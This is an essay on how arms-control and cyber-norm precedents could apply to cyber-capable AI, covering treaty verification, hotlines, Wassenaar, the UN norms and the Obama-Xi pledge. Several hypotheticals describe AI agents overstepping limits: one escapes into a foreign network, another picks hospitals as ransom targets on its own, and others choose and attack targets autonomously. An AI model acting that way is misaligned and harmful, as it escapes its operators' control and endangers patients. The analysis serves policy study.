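Suppose two rivals agree to own no more than 100 long-range missile launchers each. They first define a launcher by its size and other visible features. Each then gives the other a list of its launchers' locations, which reveals little because the other side's satellites have probably found most of them already. Analysts compare the list with photographs. To cheat, a state would have to build a large object, move it and keep it hidden, which takes long enough that a count stays roughly right for a few months.

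Suppose a treaty limited each side to 100 exploits. Defining an exploit is awkward, since one may work on three versions of a program, and a researcher's harmless demonstration may need only small changes to become a weapon. Negotiators could perhaps settle such points by convention, but counting would still fail when each side had to declare what it owns. A description detailed enough to check would reveal the flaw behind the exploit, which the rival could then repair in its own systems or use against somebody else. Even an honest total would mean little, because one exploit for a program that every hospital uses may be worth more than the other 99.

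A limit on copies of a model comes closer to working. A government could declare that 20 copies of a particular system run in two named data centres without handing over the weights, and inspectors might even confirm the number on the day of their visit. But an employee can copy the file that evening, and nothing visible from outside will change. Scharre and Lamberth describe the same weakness in inspections of military software, which a state could update after the inspectors left "far more easily than building more missiles". Inspectors cannot count the copies of an open-weight model at all, since nobody knows how many people have downloaded the file. Hatz notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

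For this reason, several of the researchers in Hatz's review would count computer chips instead. Advanced chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make them. One of the researchers, Baker, concluded that checking an AI treaty might become no harder than the nuclear checks states have managed before, if the work focused on hardware and began early.

Chip counts are better evidence of who can train a new frontier model than of how anyone uses an existing one. The same chips can run the same model to repair a hospital's software or to break into it. This work may not need many chips, since even a long simulated attack now costs little to run. Engineers may find ways to check what a chip is running, but a government could not tell from a chip count alone whether its rival was preparing an attack.

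### Hotlines and rules at sea

Several of the longest-lasting arrangements between Washington and Moscow did not limit weapons. One was the direct communications link they agreed to set up on 20 June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed both governments how badly they needed a quick way to reach each other. The link was a telegraph line with a radio circuit in reserve, and it carried written messages rather than voice calls. Kennedy, in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament".

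The United States used the hotline during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent the Soviet Union from misreading the movements of American warships in the Mediterranean. The Federation of American Scientists' history *Hot Line Agreements* also mentions its use in the 1973 war and three later agreements to modernise it. A hotline suits a situation like the one in 1967 very well, because the American government knew where its own ships were going and wanted the Soviet Union to believe it.

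The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 also dealt with ships. In the late 1960s American and Soviet vessels had bumped into each other, and aircraft had made threatening passes. The agreement barred commanders from simulating attacks on the other side's ships, launching objects towards them or shining lights on their bridges. Each navy would normally give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints went through the naval attachés at each embassy, and the two sides met every year to discuss them. FAS notes that the agreement did not affect the size or weapons of either fleet.

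The annual review faced a hard test in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. Navy commanders considered postponing that year's review. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review existed to deal with violations, and that a delay might let the Soviets argue that the agreement had lapsed. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the more lavish entertainment.

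John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that the system had "worked very well". He reported that a pattern of harassment stopped after the Americans raised it at the yearly meeting, and that the Americans in turn changed the way their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Two years later he added that incidents had become much rarer than in the 1960s. Lehman was not a neutral judge of his own navy's diplomacy, and other factors may have reduced the number of incidents, but his examples are specific and include a change on the American side.

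In 2013 the United States and Russia extended an arms-control channel, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, to cyber incidents. Washington and Moscow had agreed to create the centres in 1987 and have used them since 1988 to exchange arms-control notifications, with staff on duty around the clock. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* says officials would use the centres to make formal inquiries about cyber incidents of national concern. The countries' emergency response teams would exchange technical signs of malicious software, and a voice line would connect senior officials at the White House and the Kremlin in a crisis.

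The first reported use of the cyber channel was disappointing. On 31 October 2016, President Obama's administration sent Russia a message about interference in the coming American election. According to NBC Philadelphia, the message stated that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace and that the United States would hold Russia to it. One intelligence official called the message "muddled" because it gave no clear warning of consequences, and the Russian reply was non-committal. The blog post *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) adds that the channel was intended for technical information about intrusions that one side might misread as an attack. The White House instead used it to deter interference it believed was deliberate.

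Another difference is that the naval agreement covered actions both crews could see, such as a destroyer cutting across another ship's bow. An official asked about a cyberattack may not know the answer, or may know it and lie. The 2013 arrangement also included a working group, but it was part of a presidential commission that Washington suspended in 2014 over Russia's actions in Ukraine, whereas the naval reviews had continued after the invasion of Afghanistan.

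An incident channel for AI would probably be most useful after an event that neither government wanted. If an American company's AI agent escaped into a Chinese network, both governments would want a quick explanation. The channel would help much less with an attack that one of them had ordered.

### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

States have already tried to control hacking tools as they control weapons parts. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on lists of military and dual-use goods. Each member requires its own companies to get a licence before exporting anything on the lists. Its members include Russia but not China. In 2013, when the group had 41 members, Britain and France persuaded the others to add "intrusion software" to the controls. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces this addition to the Arab Spring, when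 it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents.

The negotiators defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts data or alters the normal running of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. They listed the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. People involved in the talks told Just Security that their target was commercial surveillance systems and that they did not want to restrict exploits used in legitimate research. But the definition was based on what the code does, and a researcher's exploit does the same thing as a spy's.

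The trouble became obvious in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department published its plan for carrying out the agreement. The draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015), covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities and products for penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to break into its own network. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused one for anything with zero-day capabilities.

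Under the draft, an American researcher who found the missing check in the volunteer's image program might have had to apply for a licence and wait before sending a working exploit to the volunteer in Germany. A criminal who had found the same flaw would have carried on without a licence. According to Hinck, even showing an exploit to a foreign colleague inside the United States could have required permission.

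Security companies and digital rights groups, which often disagree, both objected, and the department withdrew the draft. American negotiators then asked the other members for narrower wording, failing in 2016 but succeeding in December 2017. The revised list covers software designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, which is narrower than the earlier wording about operating or communicating with it. It also exempts technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Hinck thought it unclear whether these exemptions protected legitimate security products that served neither purpose. The United States did not complete its own control until May 2022, with a special licence exception for authorised cybersecurity exports, according to KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022).

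The critics' worst fears were about an American draft that never took effect. By 2017 every member except the United States had adopted the 2013 control in its national rules, according to an article in The Hill by Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had advised the American delegation. Those adoptions do not prove the critics wrong, because the American draft was unusually broad and each country interprets the list for itself. The effect of an agreed control therefore depends a good deal on how national officials write and apply the licence rules.

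Cyber-capable AI makes the problem of definition harder. Hinck listed automated vulnerability generators among the research tools that the 2013 wording would have caught. A frontier model can now do that job as well as ordinary tasks such as writing a school timetable. If officials define the controlled item by what it can do, they may catch nearly every capable general-purpose model. If they exempt vulnerability disclosure and repair, they have to know what the customer intends, which nobody can determine by examining the model. Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman was reviewing, is sceptical of bans on AI techniques for a related reason, and finds that red lines against particular harms have worked better in the past.

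A technical definition written today could also be badly out of date long before diplomats corrected it. Fixing the Wassenaar wording took four years. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would double about ten times in that period. Nobody knows whether that pace will last.

### Dual-use bans with and without inspectors

Chemistry and biology raise the same dual-use problem, and states dealt with it by basing their bans on purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids toxic chemicals except for permitted uses such as industry and medicine. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A factory may therefore lawfully handle a dangerous substance for a permitted purpose.

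The chemical and biological weapons conventions differ in how members can check whether others comply. Under the chemical convention, inspectors visit declared sites, and any member can ask for a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. Governments must answer formal questions within ten days. The biological convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Members who suspect a violation can go to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold vetoes. Members also review the convention every five years, and these reviews have added some voluntary exchanges of information.

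The Soviet Union exploited this weakness by running a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining. Inspection has not fully solved the problem for chemical weapons. No member requested a challenge inspection in the chemical weapons convention's first 25 years, and Syria's government used gas against its own people, who could not retaliate. Scharre and Lamberth still count both bans among the more successful agreements despite such violations. They suspect that very old taboos against poison helped, but no such taboo exists against breaking into computers.

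A ban based on purpose would suit cyber-capable AI better than a list of forbidden code, because it would let security researchers write exploits while still prohibiting an attack on a hospital. But inspectors would have much less to check than at a chemical plant, which has tanks, pipes and deliveries of raw materials that should match its declared business. A team preparing to attack a power grid may need only rented computers, and its preparations may look like ordinary security research until the attack begins. In this respect, a cyber agreement would start out closer to the Biological Weapons Convention than to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

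### A pledge not to strike first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these older ideas in a draft treaty to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers such AI a threat to human survival. Under the full treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban very large training runs and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored sites. An appendix describes how the two countries might get there in stages, though Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

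In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would promise "No First Use" of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and elections. The second stage would add secure lines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, advance notice of major training runs, and a confidential yearly exchange about the most consequential AI systems. Verified limits would come only in the third stage.

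The pledge does quite well on desirability. Each country depends on networks that the other could damage, so both have reason to fear reprisal, and people readily see attacks on hospitals as horrible. Neither country would have to give up its tools. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States has always refused to make that promise, which suggests that the United States might resist the phrase "no first use" more than China would.

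The pledge is more feasible because only two governments need to agree, but it has several weaknesses. The term "AI-driven" would cause repeated disputes, because investigators who find a wrecked control system may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote the code. Losing power would harm hospital patients either way. A promise not to attack these targets by any method would be clearer. The negotiators would also have to decide whether secretly gaining access to a power company's network, for possible use in a later war, already counts as use.

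Compliance would be even harder to check, because nobody can tell who attacked first until someone has established who caused the blackout. A third country or a criminal gang could provoke the reprisal that the pledge was meant to prevent. The pledge also limits how states use a weapon they keep, and limits of that kind on bombers and submarines failed in wartime. It might restrain the two governments in peacetime or early in a crisis, but it would be unwise to rely on it to protect hospitals in a war.

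The pledge is also in some tension with the final treaty, which would permit countries, as a last resort, to sabotage forbidden AI projects by cyber operations or even military force. The two do not formally conflict, because the pledge's list of protected infrastructure omits data centres. But a government might hesitate to tell a rival where its data centres are, as the second stage requires, if it expected the rival to acquire a right to attack them.

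The second stage contains the parts with the best precedents. Secure lines between officials resemble the hotline and the risk reduction centres. Notice of training runs resembles the naval practice of announcing dangerous exercises, though such notice would reveal a new capability rather than an imminent attack. Monitoring chips, as proposed for the later stages, resembles the counting of physical objects under missile treaties. It would leave a large gap for cybersecurity, because Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, some of which can already hack.

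Scher and colleagues propose making the promise first and setting up the communication channel later. The American and Soviet experience suggests the reverse order. The hotline came nine years before the first agreements to limit missiles, and it did not require either side to trust the other's intentions. The yearly naval review would also be worth copying, since the early stages of the proposal include nothing closely equivalent. American and Chinese officials could meet on a fixed date each year to go through complaints about intrusions into hospitals and power companies, and could agree beforehand not to cancel in a bad year.

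## What have two decades of cyber norms achieved?

A yearly meeting to review complaints works only if both sides agree on what counts as misconduct. States have been trying to define misconduct on computer networks at the United Nations since 1998, and the General Assembly has endorsed eleven voluntary norms by consensus. States have repeatedly broken those norms, which diplomats wrote in 2015 without AI agents in mind.

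### How the UN framework grew

Russia first raised the subject in the General Assembly, which for most of the next two decades handed it to groups of governmental experts. Each group had officials from 15 to 25 countries, who met in private and could publish a report only if they all agreed. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts four such reports, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. The 2013 group agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. The 2015 group, with members from 20 countries including the United States, Russia and China, added the eleven norms.

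Another expert group ended in 2017 without a report, partly because of disagreement over how the law of war applies to cyber operations. The United States then backed a new group of experts from 25 countries, while Russia backed an open-ended working group that any UN member could join. The General Assembly approved both, and the two groups finished in the first half of 2021 and supported the same norms. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) explains what a government should do to follow each norm.

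A second working group held eleven sessions under Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, and adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025. Its most practical product, in use since May 2024, was a directory of diplomats and technical experts whom other governments can contact about an incident. The group added no new norms and left its unfinished work to a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism.

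AI takes up little of that final report. It includes a passage on keeping AI systems and their training data secure, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that many developing countries wanted more about the security risks of AI, including malicious software written by models. The United States and Israel objected that too much attention to risks would obscure the benefits, and the European Union did not want to duplicate work in other forums. The negotiators eventually shortened the paragraph on AI and quantum computing, and they finished nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

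### The eleven norms

In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015), the experts recommended that states should:

1. cooperate to make networks more stable and secure, and to prevent harmful practices;
2. weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard attribution is;
3. not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts through computer networks;
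4. exchange information, help each other and prosecute criminal and terrorist use of networks;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression;
6. not carry out or knowingly support unlawful operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public;
7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
8. respond to appropriate requests for help when someone attacks another state's critical infrastructure, including requests to curb attacks from their own territory;
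9. take reasonable steps to keep supply chains trustworthy, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
10. encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies;
11. not harm another state's authorised emergency response teams, or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad.

Some of the wording leaves states a lot of freedom. The infrastructure norm applies only to acts "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that believes its operation is lawful, for example as part of a war, can claim to have followed the norm. Spies who read a power company's files without damaging anything do not clearly break it. Several of the other norms ask states only to "encourage", "seek" or "consider". The experts also accepted that developing countries might be unable to comply until they had the necessary skills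 and equipment.

### An AI agent, a data centre and a hospital

Suppose a company in one country, Arden, rents out AI agents. A customer pays with a stolen card and tells an agent to extort money from a hospital group in another country, Belmar. The agent discovers a zero-day in the hospitals' remote-login software, made by a firm in a third country. It encrypts the patient records and leaves a ransom note, then attacks the computers of Belmar's national response team, which is trying to help the hospitals recover. Nobody yet knows who the customer is.

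The infrastructure norm would clearly apply if Arden's intelligence service had rented the agent. Each country decides which of its services are critical, and in 2021 the experts singled out health care because of the pandemic. (The 2025 working group dropped a list of sectors from its report after Russia objected to naming any.) But the norm applies only to what states do or knowingly support, so it does not cover a thief who acts alone. It also covers only intentional damage. If an intelligence service had asked an agent only to raise money, and the agent had picked the hospitals itself, diplomats could argue for a long time about whether anyone intended the damage.

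Belmar would probably turn first to the territory norm, since its technicians can see that the traffic comes from a data centre in Arden. *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces this norm to the principle of due diligence, under which a state should not let others use its territory to harm another state. Under the procedure the experts described in 2021, Belmar notifies Arden, and Arden acknowledges the message, which does not mean it agrees with Belmar's allegations. Arden then takes whatever reasonable steps it can to stop the activity, such as ordering the company to suspend the agent. The location of the data centre does not by itself make Arden responsible for the attack, and the experts did not expect any government to monitor everything on its networks.

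This guidance is useful, but it has gaps that matter more when the attacker is an AI agent. It applies only if Arden knows about the attack, and the experts did not explain whether a government "knows" what a private company's monitoring software has recorded. They also set no deadline for a reply. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's hardest test network took just over five hours, so a real attack might be over before an official in Arden opened the message. A strict lawyer could also argue that a lone thief may be unable to commit an internationally wrongful act, because the term means a breach of international law by a state.

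Belmar would have a stronger case under the norm about requests for help. It covers malicious activity against critical infrastructure whoever is behind it, although the experts asked only for help that is reasonably available and promised no particular result.

The supply-chain norm applies to both the login software and the agent. The experts suggested that governments require manufacturers to build in security throughout a product's life. Under the norm, governments should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools. But the norm contains no test for when a general-purpose model counts as a malicious tool. The agent that robbed the hospitals, for example, may have been answering a shop's emails an hour earlier. The norm also gives officials in Arden no guidance on whether rental companies should check their customers' identities, or on what a developer should do before publishing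 a model's weights.

Once Belmar's investigators identify the flaw in the login software, the reporting norm fairly clearly requires them to make sure the maker is told, so that hospitals elsewhere get a patch. The norm would not clearly have required Arden's intelligence service to report the same flaw if it had found it a year earlier. In 2021 the experts went slightly further and suggested that governments adopt rules for handling the flaws they know about. They did not foresee a company whose model finds thousands of flaws within weeks, and gave no advice on which maintainers such a company should tell first or how long it should give them to respond.

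Arden's government would have violated the norm on response teams if it had ordered the attack on Belmar's specialists. The norm also restricts Belmar, because a state should not use its response team for "malicious international activity", a term the experts left without a definition of "malicious". Belmar's team might have an AI agent of its own that could break into the data centre in Arden and stop the attack within minutes. Belmar would call the break-in self-defence, but Arden might call it an attack, especially if other customers of the data centre lost their files.

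### Civilians who launch AI attacks in wartime

Suppose that Arden and Belmar are at war, and that the customer is a volunteer in Arden who sends an agent against a company supplying Belmar's army. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, protects civilians from attack except while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Belmar's forces therefore need to know whether they may target the volunteer.

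Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities if their act is likely to cause sufficient harm, is meant to help one side against the other, and causes the harm directly. An act meets the last condition if it causes the harm in "one causal step", as when someone lays a mine, or if it is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation, as when a radio operator passes on orders during a drone strike. A scientist who designs weapons does not meet this condition, even if the attack would have been impossible without their work.

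*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) applies the guidance to three kinds of volunteer. The first uses a language model to help write an attack program and then launches it personally. The second approves every step that an agent proposes. Existing law can deal with both. The third gives a group of agents a broad goal, starts them and leaves them to run. Over the following hours or days, the agents choose which flaws to target, write the exploits and decide when to strike.

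In that last case, Saito and colleagues argue, a machine makes all of the many decisions between the volunteer's act and the harm. The volunteer is also not part of a coordinated operation, because no other people are involved and the details of the attack have not been decided when the volunteer starts the agents. The law would then put the volunteer in the same category as the weapons scientist. It would also be hard to say when the volunteer's participation began or ended.

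They anticipate the reply that a mine also harms people its owner never chose. They answer that whoever lays a mine decides in advance what will set it off, while the agents work out their own rules. This difference is real, but it may matter less than they think, because a volunteer who names an enemy supplier and orders an attack on its network has already made the decision that matters most to the victim.

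Saito and colleagues also propose that platforms record how much of an attack the human specified, on a scale from 1 (every step) to 5 (only a goal). They believe the law works for levels 3 and 4 but fails at level 5. They place the volunteer who walks away at level 5, but that volunteer has named a target organisation, which looks closer to their description of level 4, so the gap in the law may be narrower than they suggest. They acknowledge that volunteers who run open software on their own machines would leave no record with any platform.

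Resolving this uncertainty either way would be dangerous. A broad reading would expose more civilians to lawful attack, while a narrow one would let governments encourage volunteers whom the enemy may not target. Many people could be involved. The IT Army of Ukraine, which coordinates volunteer hackers through the messaging service Telegram, gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022. When Saito and colleagues wrote in June 2026, nobody had documented civilians using fully autonomous systems of this kind in that war. The debate concerns only whether the enemy may attack the volunteers, and hospitals remain legally protected in war whether a person or an autonomous system attacks them.

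### The pledge between Obama and Xi

It is hard to tell whether norms change what governments do, because states hide their operations and nobody can count the attacks they decided against. The best-documented test is a pledge that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made on 25 September 2015. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies. The two presidents also agreed to answer each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity, set up a hotline and hold ministerial talks twice a year, and they welcomed the new UN norms.

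Nine months later, the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of 72 hacking groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests. Since early 2013, it had identified 262 break-ins by these groups, 182 of them in the United States. FireEye graphed its monthly counts, and journalists reported some of the values. The figures below for September 2013 and September 2015 come from MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), those for April 2014 and May 2016 from FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), and the earliest from The Christian Science Monitor.

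| Month | Active intrusions | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Security company Mandiant links a Chinese army unit to years of corporate theft |
| September 2013 | just over 70 | |
| April 2014 | more than 70 | The United States charges five Chinese officers the following month |
| Start of September 2015 | 10 | Obama and Xi make their pledge three weeks later |
| May 2016 | fewer than 5 | Eight months after the pledge |

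The monthly figures would add up to far more than 262, so FireEye must have counted a long intrusion again in each month it lasted. The graph therefore shows how many intrusions were active each month, and some of the decline may reflect victims removing intruders from their networks. Even so, about nine tenths of the decline came before the agreement, which FireEye called "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been under way for years.

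American officials nonetheless had reason to claim some credit. The decline began in the middle of 2014, just after the Justice Department charged the five officers. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyberattacks, and shortly before Xi's visit newspapers reported that Washington was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. If this pressure changed Chinese behaviour, the pledge may have confirmed a change that had already happened.

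James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told MIT Technology Review he thought China was keeping the agreement because Xi wanted to modernise the army and reduce corruption. Some military hackers had apparently been stealing for private clients in their spare time, and Xi's anti-corruption campaign made that risky. The army also merged its scattered cyber units, but this formally happened only in December 2015, after most of the decline, so the anti-corruption campaign fits the timing better.

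A third possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. FireEye could count only what its customers and sensors revealed. *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, concluded that commercial espionage had moved from the army to units connected with the Ministry of State Security, which hid its work better. Attacks probably did decline as well, since the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) also reported fewer of them. FireEye's executives blamed the decline when they laid off about a tenth of the company's staff.

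A year after the pledge, the American scholar Segal wrote in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that the early scepticism had been justified, but that the issue was causing much less friction between the two governments. China also made similar commitments to other G20 members, and to Australia and Germany individually.

By 2018 American officials believed that China had broken an Obama-era agreement on cybertheft. China Economic Review's *US accuses China of breaking Obama-era cybertheft agreement* quotes Rob Joyce of the NSA, who said China was "well beyond the bounds of the agreement". A US government report quoted by Asia Times likewise found that China was still breaking into American companies for commercial information. In December 2018 the deputy attorney general alleged a specific violation in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against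 Chinese Hackers*. He accused two men of working with the Ministry of State Security to reach the clients of computer-service firms in at least a dozen countries. No court had tried the men.

*Careful what you wish for*, another commentary published by ASPI, found the evidence of a breach less clear. It identifies few intrusions since 2015 that plainly contradict the pledge, because investigators would have to show why the hackers took the information. A navigation system design, for example, could help an army or a manufacturer. Like the infrastructure norm, the pledge therefore let a state do much of what worried its rival and still claim to have complied. But the United States had made a credible threat to punish violations, which gave the pledge one advantage over the UN norms.

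### Attacks on infrastructure since 2015

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' new norms. The same day, attackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and the destructive worm of June 2017, which Buchanan also attributed to Russia. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, another attack disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and operators in Germany lost remote contact with thousands of wind turbines. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denies such accusations. If the accusations are correct, Russia has several times broken the norm against attacking critical infrastructure that it helped write.

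States have also prepared for attacks that they have not carried out. Meyer writes that planting malware in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems is evidently widespread, and judges that states have often disregarded the norms. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had gained and kept access to communications, energy, transport and water networks in the United States, which China denied. The infrastructure norm does not clearly prohibit such preparations, because they have not yet caused damage. At the 2025 talks the United States asked for a reference to such preparations, but according to Digital Watch the delegations could not agree on one.

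The record on criminals is no better, though it includes one encouraging case. Ransomware gangs crippled Ireland's health service in 2021 and much of Costa Rica's government in 2022. After the United States pressed Russia about such gangs, Russia's security service arrested members of the REvil gang in January 2022 and said it had acted at American request. That is the kind of response the territory norm calls for. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation soon ended.

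The norms may have had some effect despite these violations. Governments deny attacking hospitals and power grids and do not claim a right to do so in peacetime. Victims can also cite an agreed text when they ask other countries to join in condemning an attack, but an accused state has usually been able to ignore the condemnation. There is little evidence that the norms alone would restrain a government that saw a large advantage in using cyber-capable AI against an enemy's infrastructure.

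### Two cybercrime treaties and two voluntary schemes

The thief who attacked Belmar's hospitals is mainly a matter for the police, and states do have binding law on this kind of crime. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires its members to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers and damaging data. They must also help one another obtain electronic evidence and keep a contact point available day and night. By the end of 2025 around 80 countries had joined, including the United States and Japan but not Russia or China. If Arden and Belmar were both members, Belmar's police could ask Arden to preserve the rental company's records before anyone deleted them.

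Russia pressed for a global alternative, and in December 2024 the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia and China but not the United States. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and at the end of 2025 it was still far short of 40.

Supporters of the UN Convention against Cybercrime hope it will let police work with countries that never joined the Budapest Convention. Human rights groups fear that its rules on sharing evidence, which cover any crime punishable by four years or more in prison, will help repressive governments pursue critics abroad. Security researchers worry about prosecution because the treaty does not firmly protect people who test systems in good faith. Neither treaty directly requires companies to check who rents their AI agents.

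The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace tries to involve those companies. France launched this declaration of nine principles in November 2018, and by 2021 about 80 governments and more than 700 companies supported it. The United States joined in 2021, but Russia and China have not. Supporters promise to work against the spread of malicious software and to prevent private "hacking back", in which a victim breaks into the attacker's machines. If Belmar's hospitals owned an AI agent that could hack back, the Call would give them clearer advice than the UN norms, which address states. Nobody checks whether supporters keep their promises, and they face no penalty for breaking them.

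The Pall Mall Process deals with the trade in commercial hacking tools, including spyware. Britain and France started it in February 2024, and a little over 20 states endorsed its voluntary code of practice at or soon after a conference in Paris in April 2025. Under the code, governments should set legal limits on their own use of such tools, oversee that use, buy from responsible suppliers and act against irresponsible ones. The process would cover a company that sold an AI agent specifically for breaking into phones. General-purpose models raise the same problem of definition as they do under the Wassenaar Arrangement.

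States still disagree about whether commercial hacking tools can be used responsibly at all. In the UN talks, Russia questioned whether using such tools for unauthorised access could ever be lawful. Israel, a major source of them, argued that they pose no threat to peace when states use them in line with the UN framework.

### Should the norms become a treaty?

At the UN, Western governments mostly argue that states should carry out existing norms before writing new ones. In the 2025 talks, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands tried to remove passages about additional norms, while the European Union wanted to leave the matter to the future forum. Fiji, speaking for the Pacific island states, warned against adding norms without consensus or a clear analysis of what was missing. Delegations broadly supported a checklist of practical steps for each norm but left it for further discussion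 instead of adopting it.

Russia wants legally binding rules. It joined China and four Central Asian states in proposing a code of conduct in 2015, and in 2023 it and several allies circulated an outline for a UN convention on information security. Iran also defended the passages on new norms, and China asked for a better balance between voluntary norms and law. There is a case for a treaty. The experts of 2021, including the American one, acknowledged that states might develop binding obligations in future. A treaty could set deadlines for answering a victim's request, define what a government is supposed to know, and require countries to regulate companies that rent out AI agents. A victim would then have a clearer legal claim when another state did nothing.

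Western governments reply that international law already binds states online, and that a new negotiation could reopen points that took years to settle. They also distrust the proposals themselves. The 2015 code asked states to cooperate in curbing information that incites separatism or extremism, terms a government could easily apply to peaceful opponents. Russia is also an awkward sponsor, given the accusations over Ukraine's power grid. Its position has not been entirely consistent either. In 2025 it resisted tying the use of hacking tools to the existing framework because this might make the norms look binding.

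The wider record of arms control also suggests that making cyber norms legally binding would not help much. Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal form had little bearing on whether it succeeded. A treaty would leave the main obstacles in place as long as governments could hide their operations and escape serious penalties. It would probably also take years to negotiate, during which AI models would change a great deal.

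The view that existing norms suffice also has a weakness. Its supporters can postpone every new subject by insisting that states implement the old norms first, but even if states did so, governments would still not know when it is acceptable to release the weights of a model that can break into hospitals. The gap analysis that Fiji requested would be a sensible way to decide which problems need a new norm. Governments could address many of the others, such as how quickly to answer a warning about an AI agent, by adding guidance to the norms they have already accepted.

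Meyer's organisation, ICT4Peace, has suggested that states also review one another's conduct, as they already do at the UN Human Rights Council. Each government would explain in public how it had carried out the norms and answer questions from others. Many would give flattering accounts, and none would reveal its secret operations. But governments could still say whether they have a procedure for reporting the flaws they find, whom other countries should call in an emergency, and what they require of companies that rent out AI agents on their territory.

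## Could anyone check that promises about cyber-capable AI are kept?

A government that reports on its own conduct can leave out whatever would embarrass it. Verification requires other states to check for themselves. Satellites let them do this with missiles, which are large and slow to move, but most of the evidence about cyber-capable AI is in private computer records. Which records matter depends on what a government has promised.

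| Promise | Evidence of a breach | Who holds it | What sharing it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack certain targets | Traces in the victim's network, and proof of who ordered the attack | Victims, security companies, intelligence agencies, sometimes the AI developer | The victim's weak points and an agency's methods of spying |
| To test models before release | A missing or superficial test, or a released model that differs from the tested one | The developer and any government testers | How capable the model is, and how to get the most out of it |
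| To keep models from criminals | Accounts in criminal hands, or copies of the weights outside the developer's control | The developer, police, sellers of stolen access | Customers' activities and gaps in the developer's security |
| To report incidents | An incident that a company or agency knew about and kept quiet | Whoever kept quiet, and perhaps the victim | Embarrassing failures, and systems still open to attack |

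A state may be sure that a rival has broken a promise and still be unable to convince anyone else, because sharing the proof can expose weaknesses or intelligence sources. A power company that hands over its logs to prove an attack also shows where the intruders got in. An intelligence agency that proves who ordered the attack may reveal that it was reading the attacker's messages, and then lose access to them.

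### Tracing an attack to a government

To attribute an attack, investigators usually start with what the intruders left behind, such as their software and the addresses of the machines they used. They also compare the intruders' habits, such as how they steal passwords or move between machines, with those of known groups. Connecting a group to a government may require intercepted messages, payment records or an informant.

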